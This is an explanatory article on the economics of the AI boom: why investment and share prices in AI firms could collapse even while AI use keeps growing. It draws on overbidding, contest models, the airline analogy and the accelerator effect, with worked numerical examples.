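# How AI investment can collapse while AI keeps growing

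## Demand, investment and share prices in an AI boom

In an investment boom, firms build capacity for a product much faster than before, while investors pay rising prices for those firms' shares. The present boom in artificial intelligence (AI) took off after late 2022, when companies released generative AI tools, which produce text, images or code on request. The five largest hyperscalers (very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet) were set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI equipment and buildings across 2025 and 2026, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks.

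Economists and investors have argued since at least 2025 about whether the AI boom is a bubble, but much of the argument fails to distinguish demand for AI from returns on investment. People can want a product badly, and pay for it, without paying enough to cover what investors have put in. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. It says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, had reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and that the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by that evening.

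### Use, revenue, investment and market value

People discussing a bubble usually conflate use, revenue, investment and market value. Use is how much people do with AI, measured by the number of users, the number of questions they ask or the amount of computing they take up. Revenue is what they pay. Use and revenue often move differently, because people on free plans add no revenue and a price cut can increase use while reducing revenue. Investment is what firms spend on capacity, which accountants call capital expenditure because it buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Market value is the total price of a firm's shares.

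Demand, investment and share prices each have a level and a growth rate. A firm whose yearly revenue goes from $100 million to $200 million to $300 million gains the same amount each year, yet its growth rate halves, from 100% to 50%. A growth rate can fall for years while the level keeps rising, so slowing growth in demand does not mean that demand is falling. Capital expenditure is a yearly flow that adds to the stock of capacity. A firm that spends $50 billion on data centres one year and $30 billion the next has cut its investment by 40%, but it still ends the second year with more data centres if it builds more than it retires.

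Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported growth in use, revenue and investment on 28 October 2026, but its shares fell. The Gemini AI app had reached 1 billion users and search queries were growing at their fastest pace in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which gives no growth rate for Gemini and no total for queries. Revenue from Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, rose 103% to $30.71 billion, driven mainly by AI. The much larger services business, which includes search, grew 11% to $96.3 billion. Capital expenditure reached a record $51.4 billion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The shares fell 9.79% in after-hours trading, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), which noted that total revenue and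 cash flow were both below Wall Street's expectations. One evening's trading is weak evidence of anything lasting, but it shows that a company's market value can fall while its customers, revenue and investment grow.

### Cash flow and the value of a share

Free cash flow, the cash from a firm's operations left after capital expenditure, alarmed some readers of those results. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in a quarter when it made a profit of $26.2 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that capital expenditure was 121% of operating cash flow, so operations brought in roughly $42 billion. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, in the same quarter.

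Profit and free cash flow can differ this much because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it will be in use. Only a small part of the $51.4 billion is deducted from profit in the quarter Alphabet spent it. Profit also includes gains and losses that have nothing to do with customers. Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24%, mainly because the shares it holds in other companies lost value after gaining the year before, according to Xinhua.

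Negative free cash flow is no proof of trouble, since any firm that builds ahead of its customers must spend first and collect later. What matters to a shareholder is how much cash comes later, and what that future cash is worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because investors want a return for waiting and for the risk that the dollar never arrives. The yearly return they require is the discount rate. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of methods for diagnosing a bubble in AI, give the standard formula for value today:

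V = FCF₁/(1+r) + FCF₂/(1+r)² + … + FCF_T/(1+r)^T + TV/(1+r)^T

FCF₁ is free cash flow in the first year, r is the discount rate, and TV (terminal value) is an estimate, as of the last year T, of what everything after that year is worth. Take a firm that will pay its owners $110 million in one year and $121 million in two, and then close:

At a discount rate of 10%: 110/1.10 + 121/1.21 = $200 million.  
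At a discount rate of 20%: 110/1.20 + 121/1.44 = $176 million.

The firm's customers do the same thing in both lines, but the value drops by 12%. The later payment loses 16% and the earlier one 8%, so a firm that expects most of its cash far in the future, as many AI firms do, is the most exposed to a change of mind among investors. Wang and Chen point out that small changes in the assumed final profit margin, equipment life or market share can change the answer dramatically.

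The market value of the largest AI firms rests partly on profits they have not yet earned. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) gives a rough sense of how much by measuring the weight of the world's 20 largest listed AI firms in their home countries. In the United States, these firms accounted for 11% of listed companies' revenue and 21% of their capital expenditure at the end of 2024. A year later, they made up between 30% and 40% of total market value. The dates do not quite match, and part of the gap between revenue and market value exists because a firm like Nvidia earns far more profit per dollar of revenue than a supermarket does. The rest reflects expected future earnings. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), a statistical study of share prices, makes the same point about Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple, whose valuations increasingly reflect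 hopes of long-run income from AI as well as current earnings.

### Who pays whom

The AI industry is a chain of suppliers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides it into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and applications. To trace how money moves through the chain, it helps to leave out training data and separate the hyperscalers from the smaller firms that rent out computing (neoclouds).

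| Layer | What it sells | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD) | Processors for training and running models | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, some model developers |
| Hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet) | Rented computing, and AI products of their own | Model developers, application firms, other businesses |
| Neoclouds | Rented computing | Model developers and other users of computing |
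| Model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Access to models, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude | Application firms, businesses, individuals |
| Application firms | Software that uses a model for a particular job | Businesses and individuals |
| Final customers | Nothing within the chain | Their own income |

Suppose a law firm subscribes to a drafting tool. The tool's maker passes part of the fee to a model developer, which passes part of that to a cloud company for computing time. Adding up the revenue of all three companies therefore counts some of the law firm's money several times. The cloud company bought its chips long before the law firm signed up, hoping that thousands of such fees would eventually cover the cost. Its capital expenditure on those chips is the chipmaker's revenue. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia earned $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue from data centres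 in the quarter to April 2026. Those sales are solid evidence of investment but only indirect evidence of use, because the buyers were mostly equipping themselves for customers they expected to have.

Only external revenue can ultimately repay the build-out. This is revenue from customers whose funds do not originate with AI suppliers or their investors, and it is hard to distinguish from other revenue. BIS describes a pattern of circular financing, in which chipmakers and hyperscalers buy stakes in model developers or neoclouds, which then commit to buying chips or computing for years. The supplier books a sale that its own investment helped to fund. Such a deal can be sensible if final customers turn up later, but at the time it adds to the supplier's order book without adding any users.

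Frost and colleagues found that the big American AI companies had spread from two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s to three or four by 2020–24. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and sells the app, so some of its investment serves its own products and never appears as a sale. Competition also differs by layer. Gambacorta and Shreeti, using figures mostly from 2024, put Nvidia's share of the specialised chip market above 90% and that of the three main cloud providers at nearly three-quarters, while more than 300 foundation models were available. A boom in AI use could therefore enrich firms in one layer while those in another earn thin margins or none.

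### Two meanings of "bubble"

In finance, a bubble usually means the part of an asset's price that exceeds its fundamental value, the discounted sum above. Wang and Chen write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F the fundamental value and B the bubble. Joseph Stiglitz, whose 1990 account they cite, argued that the price in a bubble is high today because buyers expect it to be higher tomorrow.

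Nobody can observe F, the fundamental value, so an analyst who finds that the price exceeds it has either found a bubble or got F wrong, perhaps by leaving out a future line of business or misjudging the return that investors require. Every test of whether prices are right is therefore also a test of the analyst's model. Eugene Fama, the Nobel laureate most associated with this objection, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and doubts that anyone can reliably predict the decline.

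*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and found 40 cases. On average, returns over the next two years roughly matched the market's, so Fama was right that a steep rise alone does not predict poor returns. But 21 of the 40 later crashed, which the study defines as a fall of at least 40% within a two-year period. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% after a gain of 50% over the market to 53% after 100% and 80% after 150%.

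These results fit together because share prices in some industries kept rising. Health shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the study's rule would have flagged them, and rose another 30% in that time. The sample of forty cases is small, and effectively smaller still because four of them are parts of the same technology boom of the late 1990s. Still, the study makes the dispute about advance knowledge look less stark, since it suggests that investors can partly know the odds of a crash but not its date. In the American data, growth in an industry's sales did not help to identify which run-ups would crash, so fast-growing AI revenue is less reassuring than it sounds.

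An investment bubble, the other sense of the word, occurs when firms build more than revenue can repay. Wang and Chen suggest testing each year whether revenue from AI infrastructure covers its running costs, one year's share of the cost of the equipment, and the return investors require on the capital tied up in it. BIS lists earlier booms that each began with a real breakthrough but drew in more capital than commercial returns could justify: the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), uses a model to estimate that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. But it defines that level by the benefit to society as a whole, so firms could exceed it and still get their money back.

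Bubbles in share prices and in investment often occur together, but either can occur alone. Shares can soar in firms that build very little, and firms can overbuild with borrowed money while their shares look reasonably priced. *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) observed that share prices had risen far beyond what the pricing of debt in the same industry would suggest. Shareholders may be overexcited, but the gap may also reflect the ordinary difference between shareholders, whose gains have no limit if AI succeeds, and lenders, who at best get their loans back with interest.

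A correction is, by convention, a fall in prices of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Both terms describe only the size of the fall. When the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, entered a correction in November 2026, that did not show whether prices had been too high before. The narrower term "valuation correction" means a fall in asset prices while paid use of the product holds steady or grows. A fall in demand is a drop in what customers will buy at given prices.

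Investment and share prices can collapse even as more customers use AI every year, if revenue still falls short of what investors paid for. This is harder to explain than a bust that begins with a fall in demand, in which customers leave, revenue drops, firms stop building and share prices fall.

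## Why firms together bid more than a market is worth

To value a young company in a growing market, investors estimate how large the market will become and how much of it the company could win. They can make sensible estimates for each company and still overprice the industry, because nobody has to check that the assumed shares total no more than 100%. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, named this mistake and blamed it on overconfidence among founders and the people who fund them. Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, also says that big markets attract unusually confident people, and that stock-market investors are guided by the prices venture capitalists have paid.

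### Five firms with 30% each

Suppose five firms compete in a market that will bring in $1,000 billion a year once it matures. Investors price each firm as if it will win 30% of the market, or $300 billion a year. Across the five firms, investors have paid for $1,500 billion of revenue a year, 150% of what customers will spend. Overbidding is when the market shares implied by all firms' valuations or spending add up to more than 100%, as they do here.

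Each firm's price looks reasonable on its own, because three of the firms could win 30% each if the other two shared the remaining 10%. But all five can't win 30%, since that would add up to 150% of the market. If the five turn out equally good, each wins 20%, which is a third less revenue than its shareholders paid for. If value falls in line with revenue, the industry loses a third of its market value even though customers spend exactly what everyone forecast.

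The error can last because different people own the five firms. A firm's shareholders tend to be the investors who think most highly of it, so each group can expect its own firm to win. An investor who notices the error can sell all five short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Damodaran suggests doing this, but he sees no way to predict when prices will fall, and investors can hardly short companies that have not yet listed.

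Investors who had paid for a fixed amount of revenue would still get it if the market grew large enough, since an equal fifth of $1,500 billion is $300 billion. Slower growth would make the overbidding worse.

### Online advertising, online retail and cannabis

Damodaran did this calculation for online advertising in August 2015. For each listed company, he fixed the discount rate, the profit margin and the investment needed per dollar of sales, then adjusted revenue growth until the discounted cash flows matched the company's market value. Facebook's market value required revenue of $129 billion in 2025. The required revenue for all the companies on his list came to $523 billion, excluding private firms such as Snapchat. He estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that the whole online advertising market would be worth $466 billion in 2025, so the companies together needed about 112% of it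 to justify their market values.

No crash followed. By 2019 the same method put the required revenue for 2029 at $573 billion, only slightly more than the earlier figure for 2025, and Damodaran read this as a gradual correction. The market then outgrew his forecast. In 2024, a year before the forecast date, Facebook's parent Meta had revenue of $164.5 billion, and Google, Meta and Amazon together sold about $480 billion of advertising, according to their annual results. Investors in 2015 had overbid for the market that Damodaran expected, but the real market was bigger. A test for overbidding can therefore give the wrong answer if its forecast of market size is wrong.

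Damodaran's other two cases ended in crashes. In 1999, 295 internet companies went public, and an index of such companies peaked at $2.9 trillion early the next year. More than two-thirds of the listed online retailers later failed, and Amazon, which survived, lost 90% of its value. In October 2018, as Canada legalised cannabis, investors valued the grower Tilray at more than $13 billion on revenue of $28 million. Cannabis shares lost over half their value within about a year. Both crashes fit the theory, but in his summary Damodaran does not add up the revenues that share prices implied for either industry, and prices would have fallen in much the same way if investors had become less willing to hold risky shares in general.

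Damodaran applied the idea to AI in late 2025. His *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* put the combined price of the businesses that own large language models at $1.5 trillion or more, against combined revenue of under $100 billion. That gap alone does not prove overbidding, because investors are paying for revenue many years away. His August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, estimate how much revenue AI companies would need to justify their price. He assumed a price of $5 trillion for all AI product and service companies and a profit margin of 20%. When the market matures, the companies would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion if that takes ten years, or more than $8 trillion if it takes 15.

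The requirement is this large because of discounting. At the 10% annual rate he used for Anthropic, $5 trillion must grow to about $13 trillion in ten years. At 13 times earnings, that value requires $1 trillion in profit, or $5 trillion in revenue at a 20% margin. The investor Roger Montgomery put current revenue from AI products at under $250 billion, so revenue would have to grow about 35% a year for a decade to reach $5 trillion. Anthropic alone, at the $2 trillion price rumoured that August and a more generous 30% margin, needed almost $1.2 trillion in revenue, more than four times the whole industry's revenue at the time.

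Whether these sums exceed 100% of the future market depends on how large that market becomes, which nobody can forecast with confidence. The bankers put the market open to xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, at $22 trillion. Damodaran called that figure "more hallucination than estimate", but he also wrote that his own framework cannot supply the right number.

### What rational rivals spend

Overconfidence may explain high share prices, but firms that understand the arithmetic could still have good reasons to spend heavily. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a simple model of such spending in 1980. In a Tullock contest, n firms compete for a prize worth V, such as all the profit a market will yield before subtracting the cost of winning it. Each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending, and no firm's spending is refunded.

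If a firm spends x and its rivals spend R between them, its profit is

V·x/(x + R) − x

The firm keeps adding money until the next dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

V·R/(x + R)² = 1

With n equal firms, R = (n−1)x. Substituting this gives

x = (n−1)V/n² for each firm, and (n−1)V/n for all of them together.

Two firms thus spend half the prize between them, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%. As more rivals join, the total approaches the whole prize but never exceeds it. For a prize of $100 billion, each of five firms spends $16 billion, wins $20 billion and keeps $4 billion.

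Much of the spending in such a contest only offsets rivals' spending, so the five firms would do better if they all halved their budgets. Each would still win $20 billion, and would keep $12 billion after its spending. But then any one of them could triple its reduced budget, take 43% of the prize and keep nearly $19 billion.

Firms can together spend more than a market is worth when the highest spender wins all of it. Rational firms must then vary their bids unpredictably, because a rival could narrowly outbid any predictable bid. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, showed that these firms' combined spending does not exceed the market's value on average, but does so about half the time with two firms and 44% of the time with very many. A single case of overspending is therefore weak evidence that any firm miscalculated.

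Tullock's contest also leaves something out. V is fixed, whereas money spent on AI can improve the product and enlarge the market.

### How spending passes the prize

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, worked out what happens when every firm overrates the effect of its own spending. In their simplest version, a firm that expects to win a share p of the prize spends p(1−p)V. Five equal firms with a prize of $100 billion behave like this:

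| Share each firm expects | Each firm spends | All five spend |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | $16 billion | $80 billion |
| 27.6% | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 30% | $21 billion | $105 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $125 billion |
| 70% | $21 billion | $105 billion |

A fairly mild error is enough to make firms together spend as much as the prize is worth. Beyond 50%, more confidence reduces spending, because a firm that feels sure of winning sees little point in paying more. In this version, three overconfident firms together never spend more than 75% of the prize's value, and four spend at most its full value. Overconfidence about shares is therefore a poor explanation for overspending if the contest is among three big cloud companies, and a better one if it includes many model developers. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also found that overconfidence draws more firms into the contest and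 can drive out those that judge their chances correctly.

In the five-firm example, investors who expect each firm to win 30% of the market pay 50% more than the market is worth, while firms that each expect to win 30% together spend only 5% more than it is worth. The same mistake by shareholders and managers can therefore inflate share prices much more than capital expenditure.

People in contest experiments bid far more than theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013), which counts any bid above the prediction as "overbidding", reports a median excess of 72%. Theory predicts that five players will together spend 80% of the prize, so if they exceeded that by 72%, they would spend 138% of it. Earlier analyses of 30 experiments, revisited in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), found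 that the excess grows with the number of contestants. Sheremeta's possible explanations include simple error and the pleasure of winning. Company boards have more time and advice than laboratory subjects, so the 72% is no guide to the size of any excess in AI.

Money already spent can also keep a contest going. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives an example in which A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. A would lose 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05, so A bids again, and B then faces the same choice.

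It can be rational for A to bid again, because another 10 cents buys a chance at a dollar, which is a good bet if B is more than 10% likely to quit. A's mistake was to start bidding, or to keep overestimating the chance that B would quit. Ned Augenblick's *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* studies commercial websites where bidders pay a fee for every bid and the last bidder wins. In more than 2,000 auctions of cash, the sites took in an average of 204% of the amount on offer.

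Shubik's dollar auction fits the race to train the best AI model better than it fits the building of data centres. A developer cannot recover the cost of a training run that a rival has already surpassed, whereas the owner of a data centre can stop ordering chips and rent the site to someone else. Even for the model race the comparison is imperfect, because the second-best developer still earns revenue and the second-highest bidder in the auction wins nothing.

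Firms that judge their own talent accurately can still invest too much if they neglect rivals' plans. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) examines the ships that carry bulk cargo such as grain and ore. When shipping earnings were high, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and their later returns were low. In the model fitted to these data, owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and only partly allow for the ships that competitors are ordering. The working-paper version (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) reports that both errors are necessary to explain the data. This evidence is more persuasive than the laboratory work because it comes from real investment decisions over several booms. AI firms watch one another more closely than hundreds of shipowners can, since the hyperscalers announce their capital expenditure every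 quarter, but a firm that knows a rival's budget still doesn't know how many customers that rival will take.

### Prizes other than profit

A firm may also value winning for reasons beyond profit, which Tullock's V leaves out. If five firms compete for $100 billion of profit and each values winning at a further $50 billion, together they rationally spend 80% of $150 billion, or $120 billion. Shareholders who care only about the profit lose a total of $20 billion.

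Established companies often invest in AI partly to survive. A search company that fears losing its users to chatbots may invest mainly to keep the revenue it already has. That investment can be worthwhile, but the revenue it protects doesn't count as new AI revenue, so comparing AI spending with AI sales makes the investment look wasteful.

Governments also fund AI, and a government that subsidises it for military reasons does not need to recover the money from customers. In October 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticised officials who think that whichever state wins the AI race will dominate the world. The group considers them wrong and argues that their policies amplify the bubble.

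Executives have said they worry more about spending too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because the company could put surplus equipment to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's results call that month that he would rather build capacity before he needed it than too late. Both were asking shareholders to accept large bills, but their reasoning is sound for a single firm. If a missing unit of capacity costs a firm $4 in lost profit and a surplus unit costs $1, the firm should keep building until the chance of needing another unit falls to one in five, so four times out of five it will have capacity to spare.

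When every firm in an industry reasons this way, together they count the same customers more than once. Much of the $4 that Alphabet would lose by building too little would go to Microsoft or Amazon, whose managers include the same $4 in their case for building. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* attributes the hyperscalers' spending partly to belief in AI and partly to a fear of missing out. It is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes.

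### Customers taken from rivals

Economists use the term "business stealing" for the loss a new firm inflicts on existing ones. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that it can bring too many firms into a market even when they all forecast perfectly.

In a simple example, the price is $100 minus the total number of units sold, each firm pays $390 to enter, and production then costs nothing. If three firms enter and each chooses its most profitable output given what the others sell, each sells 25 units at $25. If a fourth joins, each sells 20 units at $20. The fourth firm takes in $400, leaving a $10 profit after its entry cost. But total sales rise only from 75 to 80 units, so 15 of its 20 units come at the expense of the other three, whose combined revenue falls by $675. Two firms would maximize the sum of profits and customer benefit,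 but four find it profitable to enter.

Business stealing explains duplicated fixed costs, such as several companies each training a similar model. It does not explain how an industry spends more than customers repay, because all four firms still cover their costs. Mankiw and Whinston also found that the result can reverse when firms sell different products, because an entrant then gives customers something new. For example, a developer that specialises in biology may be worth having even if it takes customers from a general chatbot.

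### Whether the winner takes most of AI

The case for spending heavily rests largely on the belief that one or two companies will end up with most of AI's profits. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the arguments for this belief and then disputes them. Training a leading model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost over more of them. More users may also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Some antitrust scholars add that the industry is already too concentrated.

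High fixed costs and cheap extra output favour a firm that outlasts all its rivals, but they do not guarantee that any firm will earn a monopoly profit. While several firms remain, each gains by cutting its price towards the small cost of serving one more customer, and at that price none recovers its fixed costs. An airline is in this position on the day of a flight, when an extra passenger costs almost nothing and an empty seat earns nothing.

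Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, compares AI with airlines. In this scenario AI works and people adopt it quickly, but profit margins stay low because its makers cannot keep much of the value they create. Smith distinguishes this from a bust in which AI proves useless, which he thinks unlikely given how many people keep using it, and from one in which profits arrive after the debts fall due. DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, thinks the airline scenario is highly likely to be correct. He describes airlines as bringing "immense user surplus, next to no profits", where user surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to customers and what they pay.

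Paterson's *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business* had also compared language model developers with airlines, listing carriers that had gone bust, such as Monarch and Thomas Cook. Coca-Cola, by contrast, has rarely earned less than 30% a year on its shareholders' capital, though making a fizzy drink is far easier than running an airline. Paterson attributes the difference to industry structure and argues that usefulness and technical difficulty have little to do with it.

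In the airline scenario, firms overestimate the size of the prize, though the market shares they expect can add up to exactly 100%. Suppose firms correctly forecast that AI customers will spend $1,000 billion over the life of a product. If they expect to keep 30% of this before counting what they spent to win it, they expect a prize of $300 billion, and five rational rivals together spend $240 billion competing for it. If competition then reduces the margin to 3%, they have spent $240 billion to win $30 billion.

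Some evidence supports the comparison. Hundreds of foundation models are on offer, so a customer who uses several can move work to the cheapest. In August, Ritholtz (2026), in *My morning reads*, pointed to a Wall Street Journal report that companies big and small were mixing models and that model costs had collapsed. The forum post *Unit economics vs the singularity* suggests that even very capable AI could transform the economy while selling like electricity or oil, at a profit of perhaps 3%.

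But prices and margins need not be the same across AI. Damodaran thinks the market may split into cheap, standardised products and expensive ones for demanding work. A company that builds its tools around a client's private data would be hard to replace and could charge more. Chipmaking is different again because Nvidia dominates its specialised market. The airline comparison is most convincing for developers of interchangeable models, while the winner-takes-most argument fits a supplier that customers cannot easily leave. An investor who pays a monopolist's price for every developer is making the five-firm mistake.

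### When heavy spending is right

A large budget can still be rational. Spending in a Tullock contest rises in proportion to the prize, so a big enough market justifies almost any sum. If the prize were worth $1.25 trillion in today's money, five equal rivals would rationally spend $1 trillion between them. The five largest hyperscalers planned to spend roughly that much in 2025 and 2026 combined. Companies that already earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year could reasonably expect a prize of that size, but each further year of spending at this rate raises the amount they have to win.

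Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an Axios conference in December 2025 that parts of AI were probably in a bubble, but that in the long run "this is all going to be more than justified". Damodaran agrees in principle, arguing that a high price is not necessarily excessive. He calculated that to justify its value of $4.3 trillion at the time, Nvidia would need revenue of about $590 billion by 2030, or growth of 26% a year. He judged this both possible and plausible, but warned that competition would put pressure on growth and margins.

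If investors have paid for a fixed amount of revenue from each firm, a market that grows beyond forecasts can prove all of them right, as online advertising did for the industry as a whole after 2015. But growth doesn't protect them in this way if they raise the revenue they expect from every firm each time they raise their forecast for the market. If five firms are each expected to win 30% of the market, their shares add up to 150% whether the market is worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

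## Why slower growth is enough to cause a fall

The faster a market grows, the sooner investors who paid too much can recover their money, so a slowdown can leave them with losses even if customers spend more every year. Equipment orders and share prices also depend on how fast demand grows, so either can fall while demand is still rising.

### How long a market takes to catch up

Suppose customers spend $1,000 billion a year on a product, while the share prices of the firms selling it imply $1,500 billion, as in the five-firm example. If the market grows at a yearly rate g and the implied revenue stays fixed, the market needs T years to catch up:

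(1 + g)^T = 1.5, so T = ln 1.5 / ln(1 + g)

The market catches up in about 14 months if it grows 40% a year, but needs 4.3 years if it grows 10%. Shareholders might put up with flat prices for 14 months, but over 4.3 years they would see about 17 sets of quarterly results, any of which could lead them to sell.

This calculation leaves out the cost of capital. Shareholders who require 10% a year, and receive no dividends, need the share price to rise 10% a year while they wait, so the revenue that would justify the price rises too. It also leaves out further bidding. In a boom, investors often raise their forecasts every year, and the market then has to catch up with a moving target. Both make a large difference to the number of years needed:

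| Market growth per year | Implied revenue stays fixed | It rises 10% a year (cost of capital) | It rises 30% a year (further bidding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 4.7 | Never |
| 10% | 4.3 | Never | Never |

If investors bid 30% higher each year while the market grows 40%, the combined shares implied by their bids still fall, from 150% of the market to 139% after one year. If growth then drops to 10% and investors keep raising their forecasts by 30%, the total rises to 165% a year later. The calculation shows how far the implied shares would exceed the whole market, but it cannot predict when investors will notice.

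### Equipment orders while demand still rises

Slower growth affects investment through the accelerator effect. Firms buy new equipment to serve additional demand, so their orders depend on how much demand has grown. Clark (1917) described this effect in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*. Armstrong (1954), in *The Acceleration Principle*, credits him with the first clear statement of it and quotes his conclusion that "new construction depends upon acceleration".

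Take an industry that always has exactly enough capacity to meet demand and replaces 20% of its existing equipment each year:

| Year | Demand | New capacity | Replacement | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 3 | 500 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

In year 3 demand rises 25%, yet orders for new capacity halve. Replacement softens the blow, so total orders fall by only a quarter. In symbols, if Y is demand, b is the equipment needed per unit of demand and d is the share of equipment replaced each year, orders in year t are

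I_t = b(Y_t − Y_{t−1}) + d·b·Y_{t−1}

A lower growth rate does not always reduce orders. If demand had reached 600 in year 3, its growth would have slowed from 100% to 50%, but total orders would still have risen to 280. In this example, orders fall only if demand grows by less than 40%, ending the year below 560.

Equipment suppliers lose revenue first because they sell only additions and replacements, while the equipment's owner earns money from all of it. If prices stay the same, a cloud company in year 3 has 25% more revenue and its chip supplier has 25% less. A cloud company that expects a slowdown can also cut its chip orders before its own sales growth changes. Firms that sell machinery to the chipmaker are even more exposed. When chip orders rise from 120 to 240, the chipmaker has to double its factory capacity, but when they drop to 180, it needs no new capacity.

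The effect can occur at ordinary growth rates. In Armstrong's example, a shoe industry has 100 machines and replaces ten a year. It orders 20 machines in a year when output grows 10%, and 15 the next year, when output grows about 4.5%.

Paul Samuelson showed in 1939 how slower growth can become a decline across a whole economy. His model, which *The Samuelson Oscillator* sets out, adds the effect of investment on income: when firms order less, the people who would have filled those orders earn less and later spend less. Suppose people spend half of last year's income, and firms invest an extra dollar for each dollar that consumption has risen. If other spending then rises permanently from $50 billion to $60 billion, total income goes from $100 billion to 110, 120, 125, 125 and 122.5 billion in successive years. Over the same years, the extra investment is 0, 5, 5, 2.5 and 0 billion. It falls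 because income is growing more slowly, and this fall in investment then reduces income.

This loop is weak within a single industry, since people who build data centres spend little of their pay on AI. Circular financing creates a stronger loop, because a chipmaker whose sales fall has less money to invest in the companies that buy its chips.

Statistical support for the accelerator is mixed. In *Statistical Evidence on the Acceleration Principle* (1938), Tinbergen tested it on European industries before the First World War. Under the strict form of the principle, railways whose traffic grew one percentage point faster should also have expanded their stock of locomotives and wagons one point faster. In Britain, France and Germany, he found that the stock grew only about half a point faster. Orders could still swing far more than traffic, because half of a tenfold magnification is still fivefold.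 But in British cotton spinning and shipping, the growth of demand hardly helped to explain investment. In 1949 the economist Gottfried Haberler wrote that the simplest form had been discredited for so long that there was no need to refute it with statistics. Armstrong, who quotes Haberler, notes that the principle has always had defenders too.

Tinbergen thought that investment followed profits more naturally than it followed growth in demand. Profits fit the cotton data, but he lacked good figures for shipping. Greenwood and Hanson later found that shipowners ordered more ships when earnings were high. If hyperscalers behave the same way, their profits from advertising and retail could sustain AI investment for some time after growth in AI demand slows.

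The strict accelerator also assumes that firms have no idle equipment and that each unit of output always requires the same amount of equipment. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because better software lets a chip do more work. If every chip handles 25% more work than it did a year ago, demand can grow 25% without firms needing more chips. Demand for computing would then have to grow quickly to keep chip orders from falling.

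### What slower growth does to a share price

Share prices can fall when growth slows even if profits keep rising. If a firm will pay its owners D next year, and the payment then grows at a rate g for ever, the discounted sum of all the payments simplifies to

P = D/(r − g)

where r is the discount rate. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the price is 25 times next year's payment. If investors cut their forecast of g to 4%, the multiple falls to 16.7 and the price falls by a third. A one-point rise in r from the same starting point reduces the multiple to 20, so the price falls by a fifth. If the first of these changes comes in a year when the payment grows 10%, the share price still ends that year about 27% lower.

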